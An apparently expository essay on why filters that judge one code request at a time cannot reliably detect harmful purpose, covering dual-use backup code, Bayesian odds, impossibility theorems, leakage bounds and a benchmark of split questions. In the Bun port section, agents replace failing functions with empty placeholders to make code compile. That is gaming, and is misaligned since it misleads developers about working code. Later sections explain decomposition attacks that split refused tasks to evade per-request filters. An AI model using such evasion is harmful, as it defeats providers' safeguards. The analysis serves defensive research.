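For larger jobs, Claude can write a script that runs dozens to hundreds of agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* includes a short example that searches a website's code for missing login checks. One agent lists the files in a folder. The script then starts a separate agent for each file, with a one-line instruction naming the file and the problem to look for. The script keeps the plan and the intermediate results, so the agents don't need them.

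### Errors inside the parts and between them

Suppose that each of the six invoice functions is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all six are correct is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

If a model had a 0.95 chance of writing each function correctly, and errors were independent, the chance of getting every function right would be 0.36 for a program with 20 functions and below 0.01 for one with 100. Zelikman and colleagues cite an experiment with this pattern, in which OpenAI's Codex became much less reliable as a program required more simple string operations in a row.

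Tests on each part improve these odds considerably. Suppose the tests catch 80% of faulty functions and never reject a correct one, and the author keeps writing new versions until one passes. Of every 100 versions, 95 are correct and pass, and one of the five faulty ones slips through. An accepted function is therefore correct with probability 95/96, or about 0.99. In general, if $p$ is the probability that a new version is correct, $d$ the share of faulty versions that the tests catch and $n$ the number of parts, all the accepted parts are correct with probability

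$$\left(\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}\right)^n$$

For the invoice program this gives 0.94, so even tests that miss one fault in five reduce the chance of at least one faulty function from 26% to 6%.

Tests on individual functions don't catch errors in how the functions connect. Suppose the interface doesn't specify whether amounts are in dollars or cents. `read_invoice` returns 1250 for an invoice of $12.50, and `format_report` prints that number as dollars, so the customer's total is a hundred times too high. Both functions pass their own tests, because each function's tests are based on the same assumption as its code. An integration test with one real invoice would expose the mistake. If `run_report` connects to each of the other five functions correctly with probability 0.98, all five connections work with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. If the functions themselves are all correct with probability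 0.94, the whole program works with probability 0.94 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85, and even perfect tests on the individual functions could not raise this above 0.90.

Parsel produced an error of this kind on a HumanEval problem about converting decimal numbers to binary. Its outline required one function to update an integer held by another. A Python function can't change its caller's integer in place, so this division of the task could not work, however well the model wrote each function.

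The assumption of independence is also too simple when one model writes everything. If its mistakes tend to occur together, all six parts are correct more often than 74% of the time. But the same model may also write the tests, and those tests won't catch a misunderstanding that appears in both the tests and the code.

### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a legitimate project on a much larger scale. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for testing and packaging it. Bun was written in the programming language Zig and had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes and leaks in Bun. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and used about 50 of Claude Code's dynamic workflows, with around 64 agents running at once at its peak.

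Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. Some outside evidence suggests that the new version is in use. Willison (2026) examined the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files and the number of a Bun version that had not yet had a full release.

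The requirements were unusually clear, since the new program had to behave like the old one. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Before any translation, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then produced a table of rules for when to release each piece of memory. These two documents served as a shared interface. After a trial with three files, the workflow ran on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections.

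In Sumner's example, the translating agent had the original Zig file, the plan for the port and its own reasoning. The reviewing agent had only the changed code and an instruction to assume that it was wrong. This was enough to catch a serious mistake at the boundary between Bun and an outside library. The new code passed the library a piece of memory and released it immediately, although the library would need it a moment later. The compiler accepted the code, but the reviewer recognised that it broke the library's rules.

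Some dependencies didn't appear in any graph because they came from agents sharing a folder. Two minutes into the full run, agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents in each.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but when they finished the translation, "absolutely none of it worked yet". The Zig version had compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages, but many of them had circular dependencies. Resolving these revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which agents fixed package by package. At first, the agents took the instruction to get everything to compile too literally and replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders. New instructions to the reviewers stopped this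 within hours.

Integration testing began with 972 failing test files. Two days later 23 still failed, and eventually the whole suite passed, with over a million individual checks on each of three operating systems. Users and developers later found 19 regressions, where the new version did something worse than the old one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true), but release builds leave out the kind of Rust assertion the agents chose. One such assertion also updated a list of files, so the list stayed out of date in the released program, although everything worked in debug builds.

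Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at API prices and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. He has since fixed the 19 regressions. The port shows that this way of working can produce software that people use, at least when extensive tests already exist. A new program has no old version to compare it with, so its developers must also find out whether they asked for the right thing.

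### What this work looks like to a provider

If all 1,448 of Bun's files went through the four agents Sumner describes, the translation alone took 5,792 separate assignments, each covering one file or one set of changes. A model doesn't need information about Bun's purpose to translate a file correctly, just as it doesn't need information about the bookkeeper to write `total_by_customer`.

A provider that serves these tools should expect a large volume of narrow requests with little or no stated purpose, even from its most careful customers. The purpose may be in a specification, in an earlier conversation or only in the developer's head. Other requests do come with a purpose, since many users explain their whole project in a chat and an agent's context often includes project files that state the goal. The design of these tools doesn't show what share of a provider's requests comes from them.

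The lack of a stated purpose is therefore weak grounds for suspicion. A large project also gives a filter many chances to make a mistake. If a per-request filter had a 1% false positive rate on assignments like Bun's, it would flag about 58 of the 5,792 assignments.

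## Why does a fragment of a program say little about its purpose?

A request for one function describes what the code should do, but the code's purpose depends on who runs the finished program, on whose data, and with whose permission.

### One program with two uses

Suppose an architects' office wants to back up its project folder every night. The program needs four functions: one to find the files that have changed since the last backup, one to compress them, one to encrypt them and one to upload them to storage outside the office. A thief who wants the office's drawings needs the same four functions. For both, compression shortens the upload and encryption keeps other people from reading the files.

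The difference is that the office owns the files, has agreed to the copying and controls the storage at the other end. A user can make all four requests without mentioning this, since the code that uploads a file works the same way whoever owns the destination. Each is a dual-use request, meaning that its answer can be used in both legitimate and harmful programs.

Criminals use ordinary backup software. Cyber Centaurs (2026), a company that investigates computer break-ins, announced that it had recovered data stolen from twelve US organisations by the ransomware group INC. The group had copied files to its own storage with Restic, an open-source backup program. As Cyber Centaurs explains, Restic encrypts files before they leave the computer, avoids sending duplicate data and works with common cloud storage, all of which a company would also want from a backup. Similarly, *Rclone* (2022),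 an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, describes a program that syncs files with services such as Dropbox and Google Drive and has been used in several ransomware campaigns.

Finding such a program on a computer therefore proves little. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), a US government advisory on the Rhysida ransomware, lists legitimate tools that attackers have used, including one for copying files to Microsoft's cloud storage. It cautions against treating the use of these tools as malicious without evidence that attackers are directing it.

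### Function, intention and permission

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes computer systems at six levels: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and execution. The intention is a person's wish to solve a problem, and it lies outside the system. In the encyclopedia's example, a customer wants a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The specification turns this wish into operations: keep a list of numbers, update it regularly, and refuse any incoming call from a number on it. The same app could cut someone off from her relatives if the list contained their numbers instead.

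Even working out what a program does from its code takes some guesswork. Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster argued in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (1993) that a tool can recognise a sort or a search from the structure of the code, but not a concept such as reserving an airline seat. Nothing in operations on numbers and tables connects them to airlines. To make that connection, readers gather evidence from names, comments, the grouping of statements and their own knowledge of the subject until they are confident. Even then, they know that the program reserves seats, but not whether the customer is paying with a stolen card.

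Definitions of malicious software also depend on purpose, which is hard to infer from a fragment of code. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of malware classifications, code that damages a system is malware if someone deployed it for that purpose, but not if the damage was unintentional. The rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* likewise prohibit dual-use activities when a user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it, and the model usually cannot check whether the code is theirs.

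The problem also affects agents. In an example from *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), an agent receives an instruction to delete a file with a particular ID. The same deletion is legitimate if it serves an authorised task and a violation if the instruction came from an unauthorised source. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore defines security as a relation between an action and its context.

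### Where evidence of purpose sits

Evidence of the office backup program's purpose could come from five places, but an abstract specification or a request for one function usually contains only some of that evidence.

| Place | What it could show | In an abstract specification | In a request for one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | The office wants to recover its drawings if a disk fails | Sometimes | Rarely |
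| Names and comments | The files are architectural drawings | A few general terms | Only those the function needs |
| Target data | Which folder the program copies, and whose it is | The type of data | An unnamed input |
| Combination of parts | Whether the program can also restore files | Yes | No |
| Deployment | Who installs the program, and who owns the storage | Rarely | Rarely |

Most of these omissions follow from good engineering, including the information hiding that Parnas recommended. Other programs can reuse a compression function that isn't tied to one goal. The function takes the folder as an input so that the developer can test it on sample files before using it on real ones. Developers normally put the storage address and password in a separate configuration file, which keeps the password out of the code and lets the office switch storage companies without changing the program.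 People often decide which computers will run the program after it has been written.

A specification preserves more information about a program's purpose than a fragment does because it covers the whole program. It may also state the goal, as Li and colleagues did in a background field. But it describes requirements that many customers could share, so it rarely identifies who owns any particular files.

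The best evidence of a program's purpose often comes from its deployment, which a provider that only supplies the code doesn't see. *Everyday tools, extraordinary crimes*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, explains that data theft with legitimate tools can produce network traffic that closely resembles a routine backup. Talos recommends checking whether the organisation owns the destination, whether the account normally uses that storage and what started the program. In the INC case, Restic was the same software that honest companies use, and the investigators found the details of the attackers' storage in scripts written to run it.

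An agent that carries out the upload itself can give the provider some of this information, such as the destination address, but the address may not show who owns the storage or whether the owner of the files agreed to the upload.

### How much one request changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a filter can learn from a request. Let $H$ mean that a request serves a harmful program, $B$ that it serves a benign one, and $r$ the content of the request:

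$$\frac{P(H \mid r)}{P(B \mid r)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid B)}$$

The odds that a project is harmful after reading a request (the posterior odds) equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how common such a request is in harmful projects divided by how common it is in harmless ones. The second number depends on matched benign requests, in which harmless users ask for the same functionality that a harmful task needs.

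Suppose there is one harmful request for every 10,000 harmless ones, and requests to compress a folder make up 0.2% of each group. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds that a request to compress a folder is harmful are still 1 to 10,000. A classifier that understood code better would be no better at telling which of these requests are harmful, because they contain no information that separates the two groups.

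Now suppose that compression makes up 0.24% of harmful requests and still 0.2% of harmless ones. The ratio is 1.2, and the odds rise to 1 to 8,333. If one user sends ten independent requests with this ratio, the odds rise by a factor of

$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$$

This brings the odds of a harmful purpose to about 1 to 1,600. The user would have to send 51 such requests before a harmful purpose became more likely than a harmless one.

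Even this modest gain requires someone to know that the ten requests belong together. A filter that judges each request separately computes odds of 1 to 8,333 for each one. A provider also cannot simply combine requests from different accounts, because most of them come from people with no connection to one another.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each request adds independent evidence, which is often untrue within a project. Someone who has asked for functions to find, compress and encrypt changed files will probably ask for an upload function next, whether she manages the office or wants to rob it, so the provider learns almost nothing new from that request. Multiplying four ratios of 1.2 gives about 2.1, but the correct ratio for all four requests together might be close to 1.2. A monitor that ignored this would rate developers of backup software as more likely to be malicious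 with each related request they made.

### When fragments do reveal purpose

One objection is that real requests usually include more context. Users mention what they are working on, name the systems involved or ask for functions that few harmless programs need. Such details do help reveal a program's purpose whenever they are much more common in harmful projects than in harmless ones.

A named target can be strong evidence of a harmful purpose. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests, but only 0.001% of harmless ones, ask for a way to copy a particular person's messages without her knowledge. The harmless requests might come from investigators with legal authority. The likelihood ratio is 1,000. If the odds that a request is harmful were 1:10,000 before considering the target, they would rise to 1:10, and ten out of eleven such requests would still be harmless.

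The review criteria in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) apply to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install for AI agents. Under these criteria, a data transfer that the skill's task requires does not count as theft. A finding of theft needs evidence of unauthorised access or disclosure, and it must identify the recipient or purpose.

Names inside code can be informative too. They make up about 70% of the characters in code on average, according to *On the Generation, Structure, and Semantics of Grammar Patterns* (2020). In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues had language models summarise code before and after replacing its names, and GPT-4o scored the summaries. On ClassEval, a set of Python classes, the average score of GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7.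 GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but described changes to a grid line by line when it didn't.

Names mattered less when the algorithm was recognisable. On solutions to programming-contest problems, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. *Seeking Specifications* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 identified the intended functionality in all but three of nearly 600 attempts, including many in which the function names were missing. For some technical questions, names make little difference. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), models had to identify the type of a variable, such as a number or a list. Replacing the variable's name changed their accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points.

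All three experiments gave models existing code and tested whether they understood how it worked or what it did. A model that recognises a backup program still doesn't know whose files it will copy. Wording that mentions how the program will be used is valuable evidence, but the user controls it, so it is less reliable against someone trying to mislead the filter.

A function can hint at a program's purpose if harmless programs seldom need it. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) concludes that functions found in both malicious and legitimate packages, such as the one that opens a file, are poor indicators of malice. *RADAR* (2022) compares network traffic from malicious and harmless programs. Both often check the system time, but malicious programs much more often use proxies, which pass traffic through another computer.

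Even a trait that is clearly more common in malware may not change the odds much. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) reports a trait found in 30–40% of malware samples and 8% of harmless programs, which gives a likelihood ratio between about 4 and 5. Given the same prior odds as before, finding this trait would raise them to about 1 to 2,000 at most.

Pieces of code can provide much more evidence of a program's purpose together than separately. *From Signals to Behaviors* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake banking app for Android that reads incoming text messages in the background and sends them to an outside server. An earlier detector examined the code that received messages separately from the code that sent data. Each looked harmless, so the detector discarded both and missed the theft.

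Suppose that 10% of harmful apps and 10% of harmless apps read text messages, and that 10% of each group send data to an outside server. Each behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither is evidence of harm by itself. If the harmful apps that do one always do the other, while harmless apps combine them only by chance, then 10% of harmful apps and 1% of harmless apps do both. The combination therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10.

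The four backup functions are different because a harmless backup program combines them too. Seeing all four requests could establish that the user is building a backup program, but the likelihood ratio would stay close to 1 unless something else pointed to theft. Song and colleagues point out that a silent upload is legitimate in a cloud-backup app that advertises this function but spyware in an app that doesn't.

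Their own detector, PRAXIS, reconstructs what an app does and compares it with the app's stated function and what its user can see. Even with the whole app to examine, PRAXIS flagged 13.0% of harmless apps with extensive permissions. This false positive rate was 41 to 67 percentage points lower than those of the detectors they compared it with.

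## What can be proved about filters that judge one request at a time?

Better engineering could reduce the errors of a detector like PRAXIS, but no detector can be right about every possible program. Researchers have proved several such limits, some for programs and some for the filters around language models. Each proof makes assumptions about the programs, the users or the filter's computing power, and many ordinary requests for code don't meet those assumptions.

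### Predicting what a program will do

Suppose the architects' office wants a checker that reads any program, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether the program will ever upload a file. Nobody can build this checker. To see why, take any program Q that uploads nothing and add a final line that uploads a file. The new program uploads a file exactly when Q finishes running, so the checker could be used to determine whether Q ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for all programs.

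Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply it to filters that judge generated code by what the code does. Write $\langle M \rangle$ for the code of a program $M$, $L(M)$ for the set of inputs it accepts, and $\mathbb{P}$ for the behaviours that a provider permits. The acceptable programs are then

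$$\{\langle M \rangle : L(M) \in \mathbb{P}\}$$

Unless the provider permits every behaviour or none, no procedure can decide for every program whether it belongs to this set.

The theorem covers only what programs compute, so a filter can still decide without error whether a program's code contains the word "upload" or has more than 100 lines. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. But a question that can be answered in finite time may still take too long to answer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that a checker can settle any rule that covers only a program's first $T$ steps. For some programs, however, a checker that is always right needs about as long as running all $T$ steps.

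Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reached a similar conclusion about programs that copy themselves into other programs. *Cure of Computer Viruses* presents the argument as a contradiction. Suppose a procedure D could always tell from a program's code whether it was a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code, infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless, and infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus, so D would be wrong either way. The argument produces one such program for each detector, so it doesn't show how many ordinary viruses a detector would miss.

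Detecting a violation can be easier than ruling one out. Pérez-Acle compares three rules that a gatekeeper might apply to an AI agent's programs:

| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

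To enforce a ban on uploads, a checker can run the program and watch for an upload. Seeing one proves a violation, but the program could still upload something after an hour without doing so. In Pérez-Acle's example, a program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

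A checker can still be useful if it makes only one kind of mistake. For example, the office could reject every program that contains an instruction for sending data over a network. If programs have no other way to send data, this rule blocks every upload, but it also rejects harmless programs in which the instruction never runs. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise concludes that the theory does not rule out methods that work well in practice.

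*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) assumes that a model can produce any finite text. It proves that a filter on the model's output can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some procedure can decide which outputs are forbidden. The proof is short, because a perfect filter would itself be such a procedure.

If no procedure can correctly sort every output into permitted and forbidden, every filter makes infinitely many errors. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could make it perfect by listing them and having it check each output against the list. A filter that lets no forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. Making the filter's decisions partly random doesn't help, because it will still be wrong at least half the time on some output.

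Software that monitors a program as it runs can enforce some rules exactly. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on specific actions if it can inspect each action before it happens and stop it. If an agent makes the office's nightly backup, a monitor could block uploads to any address the office has not approved, without having to predict anything from the code.

### Answers in code

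Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for outputs of bounded length. It concerns what they call semantic censorship, which means filtering text by its meaning instead of its wording. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible encoding that a user describes.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version that the recipient can decode.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which encodings the recipient can reverse.

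Under these assumptions, a consistent filter must permit every output or none. Suppose there are only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, and the provider forbids D. Some reversible encoding swaps A and D. A recipient who knows this encoding could read A as D, so the provider must forbid A as well. The same argument applies to B and C.

The proof requires only that a suitable encoding exists, not that it would be useful to anyone. A person who could write down an encoding that swaps one harmless sentence with one forbidden program would already have the program. A general-purpose cipher avoids this problem, but the user must then tell the model to apply it, and a filter that reads the request as well as the answer can look for that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover filters that read both, such as Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifiers.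 They add that such filters still face the limits from Rice's theorem.

This result has little bearing on the bookkeeper's request, or even on a thief's request for an upload function, because both people want ordinary code they can run, which the filter can read.

### Permitted answers that combine into a forbidden one

A simpler argument in the same paper applies to much more of everyday programming. Glukhov and colleagues describe a forbidden text $w$ as a set of parts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ arranged by a structure $S$:

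$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

A filter that checks each answer can guarantee that every $e_i$ is permitted, but not that $w$ is permitted, because it doesn't check $w$. This is true even if the filter classifies every answer correctly, and whether it matches banned words or evaluates meaning. In a decomposition attack, someone exploits this by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable and combining the answers afterwards.

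The argument assumes that the user can request the parts in separate sessions and knows how to put them together. How much the user gains depends on how much of the program that knowledge already covers. In an extreme case, a model that is allowed to write single letters can supply all the parts of any program, but a user who knows the right order of the letters already has the program. Getting whole functions from the model saves the user far more work. The developer of the bookkeeper's program had to know that it needed six functions and how they would connect, but did not have to write any of them. Glukhov and colleagues don't measure this gain. They recommend assessing the risk case by case.

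A provider could rule out harmful combinations by approving a fixed list of answers and checking every way of combining them. With 1,000 approved answers, there would be a billion ordered sequences of three to check, counting repeats. The model would also lose most of its usefulness, because it could write only functions approved in advance.

Requiring very short answers doesn't solve the problem either, because even if a filter permits only two different answers, each can carry one bit of information, and a long enough series of bits can carry any text. It may therefore be more informative to measure how much each answer reveals than to sort answers into permitted and forbidden.

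### Measuring leaked information

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose such a measure. Let $q$ be a harmful question, $a^*$ its correct answer and $h$ everything an attacker has collected from the model. The attacker's confidence in the correct answer is $p(a^* \mid q)$ before the exchange and $p(a^* \mid h, q)$ after it. The leakage is

$$p(a^* \mid h, q)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}$$

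With base-2 logarithms, leakage is measured in bits. If the attacker's confidence rises from 25% to 50%, the leakage is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. If it rises from 25% to certainty, the leakage is 2 bits.

The factor in front of the logarithm gives more weight to changes that leave the attacker confident. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm is about 3.17 in each case. But the attacker can act on the answer only after the first rise, which leaks 2.85 bits, while the second leaks 0.03 bits.

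To set a limit for a filter, Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over everything the model might reply. They also allow for several harmful answers, which form a set $A_q$:

$$I = \sum_h P(h) \sum_{a \in A_q} p(a \mid h, q)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid h, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

Answers outside $A_q$ don't count, so a reply that persuades the attacker of a harmless conclusion adds nothing to $I$. A filter meets a limit $\varepsilon$ if $I$ stays at or below $\varepsilon$ for anything the attacker asks and for every prior belief in a given set.

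### How leaks add up

Suppose a filter keeps each answer below $\varepsilon$ but ignores earlier requests, as a per-request filter does. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage over $k$ answers is then at most

$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

where $D_j$ measures how much answer $j$ depends on the earlier answers once the harmful fact itself is known. The proof splits the total into what each new answer adds to the previous ones. An answer can add no more than it reveals alone plus its dependence on those before it.

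If the answers are independent in this sense, the second term is zero and the limits add up. Twenty answers with a limit of 0.05 bits each can leak at most 1 bit in total. To keep the total to at most 1 bit over 1,000 answers, a provider would have to limit each one to 0.001 bits. It would also have to know which requests came from the same person.

The dependence term can be much larger. Suppose the secret is a one-digit locker code, and someone splits it into two random digits whose sum ends in that code. A code of 7 might become 9 and 8, since 9 + 8 = 17. Either digit alone leaves all ten codes equally likely and so leaks nothing, but the two together reveal the code, a leak of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Here $\varepsilon$ is zero and the whole leak comes from $D_2$, so limiting each answer's leak to zero doesn't guarantee a small total.

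### The cost to harmless users

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple filter that can meet any limit. It passes the model's answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. If a single answer could leak at most $I_{\max}$ without the filter, it is enough to set

$$t = \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{I_{\max}}\right)$$

With a worst-case leak of 0.5 bits and a limit of 0.05, the filter passes only one answer in ten. If empty replies are worthless to harmless users, those users lose 90% of the model's usefulness wherever the provider applies this filter.

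A cleverer filter could do better, but a second theorem restricts every filter that meets the limit. It measures usefulness $U$ as the information a harmless user gains about her own question:

$$U \le \varepsilon + \inf_{q,\,p}\,(H + R)$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about her question that would remain for someone who already knew the answer to the harmful question $q$. $R$ is what the reply reveals about harmless answers to $q$. The symbol inf means that the bound uses the lowest value of $H + R$ across harmful questions $q$ and the attacker's possible prior beliefs $p$.

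When the harmless question and the harmful one have the same answer, $H$ is zero. Unless $R$ is large, the harmless user can then learn little more than the attacker is allowed to. This happens when the architects' office and the thief ask for the same upload function.

These theorems are hard to apply to code because they require a list of harmful answers and an estimate of what the attacker already believes. Glukhov and colleagues could calculate the leakage for multiple-choice questions, where a model assigns a probability to each option, but a harmful program can take countless forms. The measure also doesn't count saved work, since an attacker who already knows how to write a compression function learns nothing from receiving one but still saves an hour. The bounds are upper limits, so real answers may leak less.

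### Filters with less computing power than the model

Providers want most of their filters to be fast and cheap to run, which creates a different problem. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no such filter can reliably screen prompts. For any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, they show that there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts that it responds to harmfully, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

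The theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it. In the proof, the harmful content of a prompt becomes visible only after a long calculation that the model has time to complete but the filter does not.

Ball and colleagues prove related results for more powerful filters, under different assumptions. In the table, "efficient" means that the filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

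| The filter reads | The proof assumes | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | The model and the attacker share a secret key, and functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | All efficient filters |
| Prompts | The attacker uses a public key that belongs to the model, and secure public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
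| Prompts and answers | Time-lock puzzles, and answers whose harm is itself very hard to determine | All efficient filters, even some slower than the model |

These theorems show that models with this problem exist, not that every model has it. Ball and colleagues constructed their model for the proof and acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". On almost all harmless prompts it behaves like an ordinary model, but it also searches its prompts for hidden instructions and follows them. They defend the result by pointing out that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016.

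That is a good reason not to trust a filter around a model whose developer might have tampered with it, but a weaker reason to doubt a provider's filter around its own model. The theorem also requires a very large gap in computing power between the filter and the model. The model needs on the order of $t$ steps per token, and the filters that fail use far fewer than $t^c$ steps, for some constant $c$ below 1. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computation, because such a filter eventually exceeds that bound as $t$ grows.

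The more important difference for code requests is that an ordinary request for an upload function contains no hidden meaning, so a small classifier can interpret it fully.

### Worst cases and average accuracy

A theorem that some errors are unavoidable doesn't determine how often they occur. Suppose a model's outputs are strings of zeros and ones, and a filter is wrong about exactly one string of each length. The filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, but its error rate on random 20-digit strings is 1 in 1,048,576. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem does not give a positive lower bound on the average error.

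Pérez-Acle tested how often such difficulties arise, using 2.2 million random programs and programs designed to contradict the checker, and found the obstacle to be "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs don't represent the code people request, so the test doesn't give an error rate for a real filter. It does show that a checker can work well on most programs even if no checker can be perfect.

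An attacker who finds a kind of request that the filter always gets wrong can send nothing else, so the filter's average accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well it will stop that attacker. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning or effects specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary. A provider could then test whether its filter meets the requirement, whereas it could not test a promise that the model will never produce harmful code.

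The worst-case objection works best against the results based on Rice's theorem, Cohen's argument and time-lock puzzles, because their difficult cases are unusual programs or specially built models. In Pérez-Acle's setting, the gatekeeper has the complete code, the rule and unlimited time, so the only obstacle is computation. But a filter judging a request for a single function usually lacks information about the user and the files, which more computing power can't supply.

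The objection is weaker against the argument that permitted answers can be combined into a harmful program. That argument assumes only separate requests and someone able to assemble the results, which is how software teams work every day. It doesn't require a strange program, an encrypted message or a compromised model. It shows that checking each answer can't guarantee that a harmful program will be prevented, however accurate the checks are.

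These theorems don't show how often attackers succeed. Some attackers will include a revealing name or target in a request, and others will fail to assemble working software. A provider can't calculate its filter's recall or false positive rate from the theorems, so it has to measure both.

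## How accurately do classifiers detect harmful intent in single requests?

Researchers can't tell from the request alone whether a request to compress a folder is harmful. To test a filter on split tasks, they therefore divide a whole task into parts and give each part the whole task's label.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used a set of questions called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure how much an attacker gains by splitting a question and how well classifiers recognise the parts.

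### Questions that are worth splitting

The attacker in this study has access to a strong commercial model that refuses harmful questions and a weak model, run on the attacker's own computer, that knows less but never refuses. Splitting a question helps only if the strong model refuses it and the weak model doesn't know enough to answer it. Many existing test questions don't meet both conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computing.

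Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful. They kept a new question only if it met three requirements:

- DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, which were willing to answer, all chose the same answer.
- Claude Sonnet, in version 3.5 or 3.7, refused to answer.
- Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The procedure treats an answer as correct when the strong models agree on it, so some accepted answers could be wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 met the first requirement and 1,227 also met the second. At the end, 50 biology questions remained, about 1% of the candidates. The same procedure produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

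The researchers define uplift as the advantage an attacker gets from the strong model. Let $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ be the share of a set of questions $T$ that the attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ the share that the weak model answers correctly alone. The uplift is then

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

If the weak model gets 25% of four-option questions right by guessing and 60% right with help, the uplift is 35 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found that splitting gave attackers substantial uplift in biology, but less in cybersecurity and usually less when the attacker's own model was strong. Uplift was lower in cybersecurity partly because the guarded models refused fewer of those questions in the first place.

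### Split questions and jailbreaks

Brown and colleagues tested detection by splitting questions into parts and having a classifier read one part at a time and score how harmful it looked. They used the new questions, which guarded models refuse, and ordinary WMDP questions, which those models answer. They ran the same test on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a question it would normally refuse. The table shows the AUC of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small classifier from Meta.

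| Version of the classifier | Parts of split questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|
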